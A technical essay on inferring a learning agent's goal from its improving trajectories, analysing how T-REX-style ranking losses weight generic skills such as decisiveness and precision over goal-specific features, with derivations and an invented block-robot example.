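# Why the main direction of improvement across a learner's history is dominated by generic skill

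## How can an observer read a goal from a learner's progress?

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer the goal of an agent (a person, animal or program) from its behavior. Most work concerns agents that already perform well. A smaller line of research, dating from about 2019, studies whether an observer can infer the goal of an agent that is still learning from how it improves. If the fortieth attempt at a task is better than the first, the ways in which it is better should help an observer identify the task.

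### States, policies and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The running example is an invented robot arm at a table strewn with red and blue blocks, with a bin at one end. The *state* of the scene at any moment is the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position of every block. The robot takes an *action*, here a small motor command, and the state changes. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A *trajectory* is one recorded run of behaviour, as a sequence of states and sometimes actions.

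A *reward function* scores each state or action, and the *return* is the total over a trajectory. This robot earns one point whenever a red block lands in the bin, and nothing for anything else. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the quantity that a reinforcement learner maximises as the expected return of its policy π:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

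Here τ is a trajectory of T steps, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the return is a plain sum, which is enough for the following discussion.

The robot begins with a nearly random policy. It tries the task, makes the actions that preceded higher returns more likely, and tries again. The *learner's history* is the sequence of trajectories the robot produces, from the first to the latest observed.

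### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a reward that an engineer supplies. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem for optimal behaviour and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good.

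The usual way to infer a demonstrator's goal is to assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. If an agent is doing nearly the best it can, each option it didn't take is probably worse for its goal, so every choice is evidence about that goal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption in the field, but they point out that real demonstrations often come from several people of uneven skill.

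When an observer wrongly assumes that the learner is an expert, the errors are systematic. Kim and colleagues note that methods that fit the reward by maximum likelihood tend to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator did often, whether or not it was any good. If a beginner robot swept blocks onto the floor in most attempts, an observer who took it for an expert would infer that its goal was to put blocks on the floor. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is still finding out which films they like and samples a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system has to infer this person's taste from choices that do not yet reflect it.

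A new policy trained on a reward chosen to make the demonstrations look near-optimal also tends to perform only about as well as the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) called this a critical flaw of the methods available at the time.

### Why watch a learner?

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced the alternative with a story in *Learning from a Learner*. Alice learns a traditional Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob watches her improve, but he doesn't know the game and shares no language with the grandfather. The question is whether Bob can work out what the game rewards and then play better than either of them.

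Observing a learner has some advantages over observing an expert. The learner's mistakes and corrections show the observer what to avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) makes the same point with a driver learning a new circuit. The novice gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter, so someone who watches only the expert doesn't know what to do in them.

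The larger advantage of a history is that it shows the direction of improvement, because it contains many levels of performance in order, whereas an expert's behaviour shows only one. Ranking one trajectory above another rules out the zero reward, which gives both the same return. An observer can also use a learned reward to judge or produce behaviour better than any in the history, which is called *extrapolation*. For example, if the robot's tally of red blocks rises from none to three over its history, a reward that increases with the tally will rate eight above three, even though nobody has seen the robot bin eight.

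All of this assumes that the learner's goal does not change. Jacq and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both model a learner whose true reward function stays fixed and only its policy changes. The block robot likewise has the same reward function on its first attempt, when it cannot close its gripper on anything, as on its last. Any difference between its early and late trajectories therefore comes from competence (or luck), and the observer has to infer the goal from behavior that varies for those reasons.

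One way to infer a learner's goal is to model how it learns. Jacq and colleagues assume that each new policy favours actions according to a specific exponential function of their estimated value under the old one. They prove that two consecutive policies then determine the reward, up to changes that don't affect which policy is best, if the observer also knows a couple of the learner's settings and how the environment responds to actions. Ramponi and colleagues instead assume that the learner moves its policy along the gradient of its expected return, and they search for the reward that best reproduces its steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) likewise assumes that the learning rate is known and small.

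The guarantees are weaker when the observer assumes less about the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero. This observer can still achieve nearly optimal behaviour, but no method can guarantee recovery of the reward function itself. The observer's strategy is to assume that the learner's most recent action in each state is the best one. This amounts to imitation, so it doesn't help the observer do better than the learner.

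### T-REX, step by step

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not model the learning process. It needs only the order of the trajectories and the states in them, not the actions.

The method starts with a set of demonstrations of varying quality. In the experiments on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent to run forward with the true reward. They saved its policy every 5 training steps, for 500 steps, and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each saved policy. To leave room for improvement, they kept only the poor trajectories, for instance the worst 9, 12 or 24 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and ranked them from worst to best.

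The algorithm next draws two trajectories at random, cuts a short clip from each (50 time steps in the robot experiments), and labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 such pairs per reward network. Cutting clips turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training examples, but some labels are wrong because a good trajectory has bad moments. For most of the Atari video games, they added a rule that the clip from the better trajectory must start no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one, so the labels partly reflected elapsed time even though the ranking came from game scores. This worked better than random clips, and they suggest as one reason that it favours rewards which rise as the game goes on.

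A neural network then assigns a number to each state. Write this learned reward as r̂_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The predicted return of a clip c, written R̂_θ(c), is the sum of these numbers over its states. Training adjusts θ to reduce a *ranking loss*:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(w,\,b)} -\log\left(\frac{e^{\hat{R}_\theta(b)}}{e^{\hat{R}_\theta(b)} + e^{\hat{R}_\theta(w)}}\right)$$

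The sum runs over the training pairs, where b is the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory and w the clip from the lower-ranked one. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct ordering, and its form comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. If the network gives the higher-ranked clip a total of 3 and the lower-ranked clip a total of 1, the fraction is about 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal totals would give a fraction of 0.5 and add 0.69, and reversing the original totals would add 2.13. Each pair's contribution depends only on the gap between its two totals. The formula has no term for the learner's goal, so any property of the states that helps to tell higher-ranked clips from lower-ranked ones can reduce the loss.

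In the last step, a fresh policy is trained by reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of the true one. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random pairs, rescaled their outputs and averaged them. They also added a penalty on joint torque by hand. They checked that the penalty alone does not make the robots run, so the learned reward contributed to the running. Still, a preference for efficient movement is the kind of general-purpose skill at issue here, and the researchers supplied part of it in these experiments. The new policies often outperformed the best demonstration.

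T-REX is still in use. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses its loss and random clips to add rewards to stored recordings of behaviour, including data from a 3D game environment, and then trains policies on the result.

### Ranking by return and ranking by time

In most of their experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by true return. Sestini and colleagues also rank by episode reward, as a stand-in for human preferences. In another test, Brown and colleagues paid online workers to read a short description of an Atari game's aim, watch pairs of videos and pick the better performance in each pair. The majority choices agreed with the true order for 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. In each of these cases, the ranking comes from a source with access to the goal, so it carries information about the goal.

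Ranking by time needs no such judge. Brown and colleagues ranked their simulated-robot demonstrations in the order the learner produced them, assuming that later ones were better. This is the version that matters for an observer who does not know the goal.

Ranking attempts by return can give a different order from ranking them by time. For example, the block robot might jerk and fumble in attempt 25 but get two red blocks into the bin, then move smoothly in attempt 40 and bin four blue ones. Ranking by return puts attempt 25 on top, so the pair counts in favour of red blocks and against smooth movement. Ranking by time reverses both conclusions. Such pairs are rare for a learner that improves steadily, and the two orders nearly match, but Ramponi and colleagues warn that many learning algorithms do not improve steadily, and neither do people. Success with return-ranked trajectories is therefore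 weaker evidence about time-ranked ones than it might seem.

Two relatives of T-REX obtain their order in other ways. D-REX, as *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes it, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, injects noise into the copy, and assumes that performance falls as the noise grows, so it ranks behavior by randomness. The second relative is "progress rewards" for robots, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Many of these methods also learn from temporal order, but from the order of moments *within* one successful demonstration. During a single run the robot's skill hardly changes while the blocks move steadily into the bin, so later moments differ from earlier ones mainly in how much of the task is complete. Skill does change across a whole history, so good results from ordering moments within a demonstration do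 not necessarily transfer to ordering behavior across a learner's history.

### What grows when the block robot learns

A *feature* is a measurable property of a trajectory, and four of them are enough for the block robot:

- **Decisiveness:** how little its choice of action varies when it faces the same state. This is the reverse of *policy entropy*, which measures how spread out the choice is and equals zero for a robot that always acts the same way.
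- **Coverage:** how many different states it reaches, such as positions of the gripper and arrangements of the blocks.
- **Precision:** how closely and repeatably the arm's executed movement matches the intended one.
- **Red blocks binned:** a plain count.

Ramponi and colleagues, like many others in the field, write the reward as a weighted sum of features. The robot's return puts a weight of one on red blocks binned and zero on decisiveness, coverage and precision. Yet those three grow as it learns, because a robot that dithers, stays in one corner or misses its grip will not bin many blocks of any colour. A second robot at the same table, with the goal of stacking the blue blocks, should improve on the same three features. An observer who recorded only those features would struggle to tell the two robots apart. Decisiveness, coverage and precision are *generic skills*, abilities that help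 with many goals and so do not show which one the learner has. Red blocks binned is a *goal-specific feature*, one that matters under this robot's reward function and under few others.

The thesis examined here is that a reward function scoring a learner's later behaviour above its earlier behaviour mostly captures generic skills, because those skills dominate the *main direction of improvement*. This is the direction in feature space along which early and late behaviour differ most. If the thesis is right, a new policy that trains on this reward beyond the best observed trajectory will amplify generic skills more than it advances the learner's own goal.

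No single paper appears to make this whole argument. Some steps follow from the mathematics of the loss, others rest on measurements of learning agents, and a few are conjecture. The thesis also depends on how much each feature improves relative to the others. The number of red blocks binned rises too, and if it rises far enough and reliably enough compared with the other three features, the observer's reward will reflect it and the thesis will be false for this robot.

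## What does a ranking loss learn from early and late behaviour?

Decisiveness, coverage, precision and the count of red blocks all rise as the block robot learns. Training determines how much weight each increase gets in the observer's learned reward. If the reward is linear in the features, these weights can be derived in a few lines of algebra from standard results about logistic regression. Applying those results to a learner's history is a derivation, not a measurement.

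The learned return is a weighted sum, w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is the list of a trajectory's features and w is a list of weights. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) use the same form in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced D-REX. They point out that the features can be as complicated as the activations of a deep network, so linearity restricts the argument less than it might seem to.

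Now take one early and one late trajectory, and let d be the late one's features minus the early one's. T-REX's ranking loss for this pair becomes

$$\ell(w) = -\log \sigma(w \cdot d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The ranking loss is logistic regression on the differences between late and early behaviour, so a feature's starting level doesn't affect the loss.

### The first step follows the mean difference

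Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair that direction is

$$-\nabla \ell(w) = \big(1-\sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\, d$$

The factor in front of d is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong order. Training usually starts near w = 0, where the model has no opinion and the factor is ½ for every pair. Averaged over all pairs of one early and one late trajectory, the first step is therefore ½Δ, where the *mean difference* Δ is the average features of late trajectories minus those of early ones. This needs no assumption about how the features are distributed. (T-REX draws pairs from the whole history and not just from its two ends. The first step then follows the average difference over those pairs, which still points along Δ if the features rise in step.)

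The closest published analysis concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with a loss of this same logistic form. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data. They show that any spurious feature with a nonzero mean difference gains weight from the first gradient step.

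Generic skills act as the spurious features in a learner's history, but the observer is worse off than in Moya and colleagues' model. In that model, people order each pair, and their preferences depend only on the causal features. When an observer ranks by time, the order depends on when each behaviour occurred, and the robot's goal affects that order only indirectly.

### Where training settles

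As training goes on, pairs that the model already orders correctly pull less on the weights, and noisy features lose ground to reliable ones. Let Σ be the *within-stage covariance*, which describes how features vary among trajectories from the same stage of learning. Suppose that early and late features both follow Gaussian distributions with this covariance and differ only in their means. The difference d between a random late trajectory and a random early one is then Gaussian too, with mean Δ and covariance 2Σ. If someone swapped the two trajectories, the mean would be −Δ. The log-odds that the pair is in the right order work out as

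$$\log\frac{p(d \mid \text{right order})}{p(d \mid \text{swapped})} = 2\Delta^{\top}(2\Sigma)^{-1}d = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d$$

The average ranking loss is lowest when the model's log-odds, w·d, equal the true ones, so the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δ. These are the weights given by linear discriminant analysis. When the features vary independently, each feature's weight is its mean change divided by its within-stage variance.

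Moya and colleagues derive the same direction without the Gaussian assumption, by assuming instead that the score differences w·d stay small. With DPO's strength setting at 1, their optimum satisfies Mw = 2Δ, where M is the average of ddᵀ. For independent early and late trajectories, M equals 2Σ + ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying M by Σ⁻¹Δ gives a multiple of Δ, so the solution is Σ⁻¹Δ scaled down. In experiments with five causal and five spurious features, the trained weights on the spurious features matched the formula. When the scores were too large for the approximation, a second-order correction restored the match.

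Neither calculation covers a history in which some choice of weights puts every pair in the right order. The loss then has no minimum, because doubling those weights always lowers it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in unregularised training on such a history, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges to the *maximum-margin* direction. For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest score gap among all the pairs as large as possible. Only the pairs with that smallest gap determine it. The theorem applies to models without an intercept, which suits pair differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents it as a standard example of how an optimiser picks one solution among many.

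The theorem is only a rough guide to actual reward learning. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction converges extremely slowly, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX for 10,000 steps on the robot tasks. They also used Adam for T-REX, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the limit.

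The maximum-margin direction is still close to the other two solutions in the simple case where the pair differences fill an ellipsoid around Δ whose shape matches the within-stage noise. Minimising the length of w, subject to a score gap of at least 1 everywhere in the ellipsoid, gives weights proportional to (I + cΣ)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive number that depends on the ellipsoid's size. These weights point nearly along Δ when c is near zero and nearly along Σ⁻¹Δ when c is very large.

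### The block robot in numbers

Each of the robot's features is on a scale from 0 to 1, with red blocks measured as the fraction of the table's ten red blocks that the robot puts in the bin. In this invented example, decisiveness rises by 0.6 between the early and the late stage, coverage by 0.5, precision by 0.6 and red blocks by 0.2, which is two blocks. Within a stage, the three generic features each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation for red blocks is 0.2, because a lucky or unlucky grasp easily shifts the count by a block or two. For now, the features vary independently.

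The late trajectories score higher than the early ones by w·Δ on average, and each feature supplies its own weight times its own change.

| Feature | Mean change | Deviation | Weight if w = Δ | Share of score gap | Weight if w = Σ⁻¹Δ | Share of score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 35.6% | 60 | 36.7% |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24.8% | 50 | 25.5% |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 35.6% | 60 | 36.7% |
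| Red blocks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0% | 5 | 1.0% |

The generic features supply about 96 per cent of the gap after the first step and 99 per cent at the Gaussian optimum. This is partly because a feature that changes a third as much also gets a third of the weight, so it supplies a ninth as much of the gap. Further training lowers the relative weight of the red blocks because their count is noisy. The weight on decisiveness goes from 3 times theirs to 12 times.

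The red-block count alone puts about 76 per cent of early–late pairs in the right order. Decisiveness alone misorders only about one pair in 90,000, so the count has almost nothing left to add. With all four features, the weights Σ⁻¹Δ would misorder roughly one pair in a trillion. Any history that someone could record would therefore be separable, and long unregularised training would drift towards the maximum-margin direction. By the ellipsoid calculation, the generic share in that direction is also between 96 and 99 per cent.

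These percentages depend heavily on the invented inputs. If the red-block fraction rose by 0.6 with a deviation of 0.1, as precision did, its share would be 27 per cent under either set of weights. That is a substantial part of the reward, and an observer could probably tell the red-block robot from one that stacks blue blocks. But the red-block fraction would have to rise by nearly ten within-stage deviations to supply half of the gap at the Gaussian optimum, compared with six for decisiveness and precision, because it would have to match the combined contribution of three generic features.

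The example may count generic skill three times, since decisiveness, coverage and precision might be three readings of one underlying ability. If a single generic feature that improved by six deviations replaced them, a goal feature that also improved by six would supply half of the gap instead of 27 per cent. So the thesis needs either several distinct generic skills or one that improves much more reliably than the goal feature. Whether real learners have this profile is an empirical question, and the algebra does not explain why generic features would change more.

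### Change relative to scale and noise

The claim that the learned reward fits whatever varies most in the history is wrong in two ways.

A feature's share of the score gap can depend on its units. Suppose the observer records red blocks as a count instead of a fraction. The count rises by 2 over the same history, with a deviation of 2. With w = Δ, red blocks now supply 80 per cent of the score gap instead of 4, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. With the weights Σ⁻¹Δ, their share stays at 1 per cent, because changing the units rescales the noise along with the signal. A claim about what dominates early in training, or in the maximum-margin limit, is therefore partly a claim about how the inputs were scaled. Rescaling every feature to the same overall spread, a common step before training, removes the dependence on units but is itself a choice of scale.

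The other mistake is to confuse change with variation. The direction in which a set of trajectories varies most is its *first principal component*. For equal numbers of early and late trajectories, the covariance of the whole set is

$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first principal component is the direction in which this matrix is largest. It coincides with Δ if the within-stage noise is the same in every direction, and it is close to Δ if the change between stages is large compared with the noise. For the block robot, the change is large compared with the noise, and the angle between the first component and Δ is about 1.5 degrees.

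The first principal component and the direction the ranking loss learns can also be completely different. Suppose the experimenter scatters the blocks afresh before each attempt, and a fifth feature records how widely they are spread. This feature has a deviation of 1 and no trend over time. It now accounts for most of the variation in the history, so the first principal component points along it. But its mean difference between early and late attempts is zero, so the ranking loss gives it no weight if it is independent of the other features. A principal component analysis of a history can therefore give a badly wrong picture of what the ranking loss would learn. Noise affects the ranking loss only by making differences between early and late behaviour less reliable.

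### Aims that never change

A different robot earns points for red blocks but loses many points if it touches a glass at the edge of the table. Its designers started it with a policy that avoids the glass, so it never touches the glass, and its average distance from it, or clearance, is the same in early and late attempts. The mean difference for clearance is therefore zero, and so is its weight under w = Δ. A larger penalty would not change that weight, because the robot's history would be the same.

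Brown, Goo and Niekum write that if a feature is equally common at all of D-REX's noise levels, it probably has no effect on the true reward and "can be ignored". This is a sensible guess when noise would disturb the aim. If random movements would often knock the glass, for example, adding noise to the robot's policy would reveal that the robot had been avoiding it. The guess is much weaker for a learner's own history, where nobody has added noise, because an aim that the learner satisfied from the start can't be detected from the order of its attempts.

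Correlations between features change the weights given by Σ⁻¹Δ, and can make them better or worse. Suppose the glass-avoiding robot's precision rises by 0.6 while its clearance stays the same, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1 within a stage. If the two vary independently within a stage, their weights are 60 and 0. If steadier attempts also keep farther from the glass, with a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 80 and −40, so the learned reward increases as the arm gets *closer* to the glass. Clearance gets a negative weight because it helps correct for noise in precision. An attempt with unusually large clearance was probably steady for its stage, so its high precision is weaker evidence that it came late. If precision and clearance were negatively correlated, clearance would get a positive weight, which would be correct only by coincidence.

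Moya and colleagues call this mechanism correlation leakage. They prove that a spurious feature generically gains weight if its mean difference is nonzero or if it correlates with the causal features. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) stress that both conditions are properties of the training distribution, so more comparisons from the same source do not remove them.

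The same effect can change the weight on the goal itself. In the original example, the red-block count was independent of precision, which is hard to believe because an arm that moves more precisely on a given attempt should bin more blocks. With a within-stage correlation of 0.3 between the two, the weight on red blocks at the Gaussian optimum falls from +5 to about −4.4. The weight is negative at any correlation above one sixth.

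Within a stage, an attempt that is one standard deviation more precise has on average 0.3 standard deviations more red blocks. Late attempts are six standard deviations more precise than early ones, so this pattern predicts that they should have 1.8 standard deviations more red blocks, but they have only one more. Late attempts therefore have fewer red blocks than their precision predicts, and among equally precise attempts, a higher count is evidence that the attempt came early. A reward learned from this ordering would penalise a policy for placing more red blocks, which is what the learner was trying to do.

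This may be the most worrying result in the linear analysis, but it depends on two conditions. First, the observer has to train close to the optimum, since the first gradient step still gives red blocks a positive weight. Second, the goal feature has to rise by less than the generic improvement predicts. If it rises by more, its weight stays positive.

### Why more comparisons may not help

Each ranked pair gives some information about these weights because it requires w·d > 0, which excludes half of all possible weight directions. This confines w to a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero.

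Brown, Goo and Niekum define reward ambiguity as the volume of weight vectors that the data have not yet excluded. They prove that k random comparisons reduce the ambiguity from wrong weights to about 1/2ᵏ of its initial size, so seven would remove more than 99 per cent. The proof assumes that the comparisons are drawn at random from all possible pairs of trajectories in the environment and ordered by the true reward, and that each one excludes about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The researchers acknowledge that sampling in this way is infeasible in practice.

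A learner's history can be far from a random sample. Twelve trajectories, a typical number in T-REX's robot experiments, form 66 pairs. Under the theorem, 66 random comparisons would leave about one part in 74 quintillion of the original ambiguity. But suppose the learner improves along a straight line in feature space, so that each trajectory's features equal the first one's plus some multiple of Δ. All 66 differences are then parallel and impose the same condition, w·Δ > 0, so together they only halve the ambiguity. T-REX's 5,000 clip pairs would also only halve it if the clips differed only along the same line.

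Real histories are not perfectly straight, but small deviations change little. If every difference lies within 10 degrees of Δ, then any weight vector within 80 degrees of Δ satisfies all of the comparisons, however many there are. With four features, these vectors still cover 39 per cent of all directions.

Larger deviations reduce the ambiguity, but they can also rule out the true reward. The red-block robot's true weights satisfy a comparison only if the later trajectory has more red blocks. In the numerical example with independent features, the later trajectory has fewer red blocks in about 24 per cent of early–late pairs, and each such pair excludes the true reward. An observer who ranks by time and insists on fitting every pair will therefore soon reject the true reward. The ranking loss tolerates some errors, but each of those pairs still counts as evidence against a reward for red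 blocks.

A different loss function would not solve the problem. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) propose a loss that compares a trajectory's predicted rank with a human rating. They prove that its solutions are exactly the reward functions that respect the ratings, provided that the ratings contain no errors and the true reward is among the candidates. No other objective can narrow that set without further assumptions, because the ratings give only an order. When a trained network ends up with one particular reward from the set, that choice comes from the optimiser and the scaling of the features rather than from evidence about the goal.

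A tie between two options is more informative than a strict preference. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a blog post about Moya and colleagues' work, explains that a strict preference keeps the weights on one side of a boundary, while a tie puts them on the boundary itself and so removes one dimension of freedom. A history ranked by time contains no ties, because the observer doesn't know which of the robot's attempts were equally good by the robot's own standard.

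### What neural networks add

T-REX's neural network has to learn its own features from the raw states. Its solution has no closed form, but several studies suggest that the linear analysis still partly applies.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied how fast DPO teaches a language model different opinions and traits, for instance whether it answers yes or no to statements typical of an agreeable person. They define *preference distinguishability* as the distance between the model's average internal representation of the statements it should accept and its average for those it should reject. This is the length of Δ, measured inside the network. When they trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable traits. The pattern held when they trained the whole network, and also with Mistral-7B.

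Im and Li also trained on several traits at once, which is closer to the observer's situation. They proved that the first update is proportional to the average of the traits' mean differences, and measured each trait's priority by how well its own mean difference aligns with that average. Traits with higher priority improved faster in joint training. If the block robot's four features counted as four such traits, with no overlap between them, their priorities would be in the ratio 36 : 25 : 36 : 4, matching the table's shares for w = Δ. But this evidence is about the speed of learning, and a trait that the network learns slowly may still catch up by the end.

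Moya and colleagues mixed causal and spurious features through a random nonlinear function, so that the network could not read either kind directly, and trained it on preferences that followed the causal features. On test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, the trained network chose correctly only about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The blog post reports that this figure did not change as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The observer of a learner has a similar problem, because drawing more pairs from one history changes neither Δ nor Σ.

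A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed a milder version. Moya and colleagues trained it to choose between hotels whose value depended on price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details such as the building's age tracked that value almost perfectly. The model was right 92 per cent of the time on data with the same correlation, 74 per cent when the correlation disappeared and 64 per cent when it reversed. It had learned a good deal about what makes a hotel valuable, but it also relied on the irrelevant details. Outside such controlled tests, *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and markers of confidence among the shortcuts that reward models for language models learn from human preferences, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* also includes agreeable tone.

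Neural networks also have a bias that the linear formulas lack. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data with two hidden features. The core feature predicted the label 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut feature was no more predictive, but they amplified its signal in the input. Their baseline was linear discriminant analysis, the rule that gives Σ⁻¹Δ and the best possible classifier for their data.

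Linear models stayed close to this baseline. Networks with a single hidden layer of a standard nonlinear kind relied on the shortcut more than the baseline did, and deeper networks relied on it even more. With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the shortcut even though it was the less predictive of the two. Similarly, an image classifier relied on the colour of a large circle over that of a small square, although the square's colour was more predictive. T-REX's reward network for the simulated robots had three hidden layers of the same nonlinear kind, so there is good reason to expect its reward to depart from Σ⁻¹Δ in favour of whatever is easy to extract.

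Two papers link a feature's availability to how quickly a network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network's outputs change together during training. It measures availability by how closely a feature lines up with the patterns the network fits fastest, and extends this measurement from artificial to realistic datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that early in training a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core one if the spurious feature is strong and common enough in the data.

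It is less clear which of the block robot's features are the available ones. A T-REX network scores one state at a time, and a single state does not show how decisive a policy is or how repeatable its movements are. The network can reward these skills only through visible traces, such as joint speeds that settle down or a gripper that lines up with a block. If the observer records joint readings, these traces are present in every state, while the network has to combine the positions of the block and the bin to detect that "a red block is in the bin". If the observer uses video, a bin that fills up with red blocks changes a large patch of the image, while a slight tremor of the gripper changes a few pixels. By analogy with the circle and the square, the network might rely on generic skill even more than Σ⁻¹Δ predicts with joint readings, and less with video. Both predictions are conjectures.

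## Why would generic skill change more than the goal-specific part?

The block robot's precision rose three times as much as its red-block fraction by assumption. The most general reason a real learner would improve in this way is that it can change its behaviour only through its policy's parameters, and changing a parameter to help with the goal usually affects other features too.

### One small step of learning

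Suppose the learner follows the gradient of its expected return. Write θ for the policy's parameters (the weights of a neural network, for instance), ψ for the average features of the trajectories that the policy produces, and ω for the learner's own reward weights. The expected return is then ω·ψ. Let J be a table of sensitivities, with a row for each feature and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that feature rises as that parameter rises. The gradient of the return is Jᵀω, so a learning step of size α is

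$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha J^{\top}\omega$$

Ramponi and colleagues use this update to infer ω from changes in the learner's parameters. An observer who ranks trajectories sees features instead, and for a small step these change by J times the change in the parameters:

$$\psi_{\text{new}} - \psi \approx J\,(\alpha J^{\top}\omega) = \alpha G\omega, \qquad G = JJ^{\top}$$

This second line follows from their model, but it is not one of their results. The matrix G has a row and a column for each feature. A diagonal entry measures how strongly the parameters can change one feature. An off-diagonal entry measures how much two features depend on the same parameters, and it is large and positive when the changes that raise one also raise the other. When the learner pursues the goal ω, an observer sees its features change in the direction Gω.

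Take a robot arm with only two parameters. One unit more of *steadiness* raises precision by 3 and red blocks binned by 1, because a steadier arm drops fewer blocks. One unit more of *attraction to red* raises red blocks binned by 1 and leaves precision alone. With precision listed first,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

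The robot earns nothing for precision and one point per red block, so ω = (0, 1). Both parameters raise the red-block count equally, so the gradient raises both by the same amount. Without the factor α, precision rises by 3 and the red-block count by 2, so precision changes more even though it earns no reward.

The first training step on the ranking loss would give the learned reward these same proportions, and precision would account for 9/13 (69 per cent) of the score gap. Near the Gaussian optimum the weights are Σ⁻¹Gω, so they also depend on the noise. An observer who knew G could undo the multiplication by G, but T-REX does not try to estimate G.

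An unrewarded feature can move further than the goal only if it shares parameters with the goal and responds to the parameters more strongly than the goal does. The second condition follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of an off-diagonal entry can't exceed the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries. The overlap of 3 can exceed the goal's entry of 2 only because precision's entry, 9, is larger still.

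Like the score gap, this comparison depends on units. If precision were measured in units three times as large, it would rise by 1 while red blocks rose by 2. A ranking loss trained to its optimum responds to change relative to within-stage noise, and G does not guarantee that generic features change more relative to that noise.

The algebra also limits how much generic skill can hide the goal. The learner's own return changes by αωᵀGω, and ωᵀGω is never negative because it is the squared length of the gradient Jᵀω. It is zero only if no small change in the parameters would alter the return. Otherwise, a gradient learner's history contains some movement (the 2 in the example) in the direction of its intent, at least while the steps are small.

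### Averaging over goals

The same G would act on any other goal the robot might have had. If every direction of ω is equally likely, about 99 per cent of the squared change lies along G's leading eigenvector, which is roughly (0.94, 0.35) in feature space. G stretches a goal by a factor of 10.1 along this direction and by only 0.89 at right angles to it. The squares of these factors are 102.2 and 0.8, so the first makes up 99 per cent of the total. If G stretched all directions equally, the figure would be 50 per cent.

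The red-block goal points 70 degrees away from the leading direction, but the change it produces is only 13 degrees away from it. Two robots with quite different goals could therefore have very similar histories.

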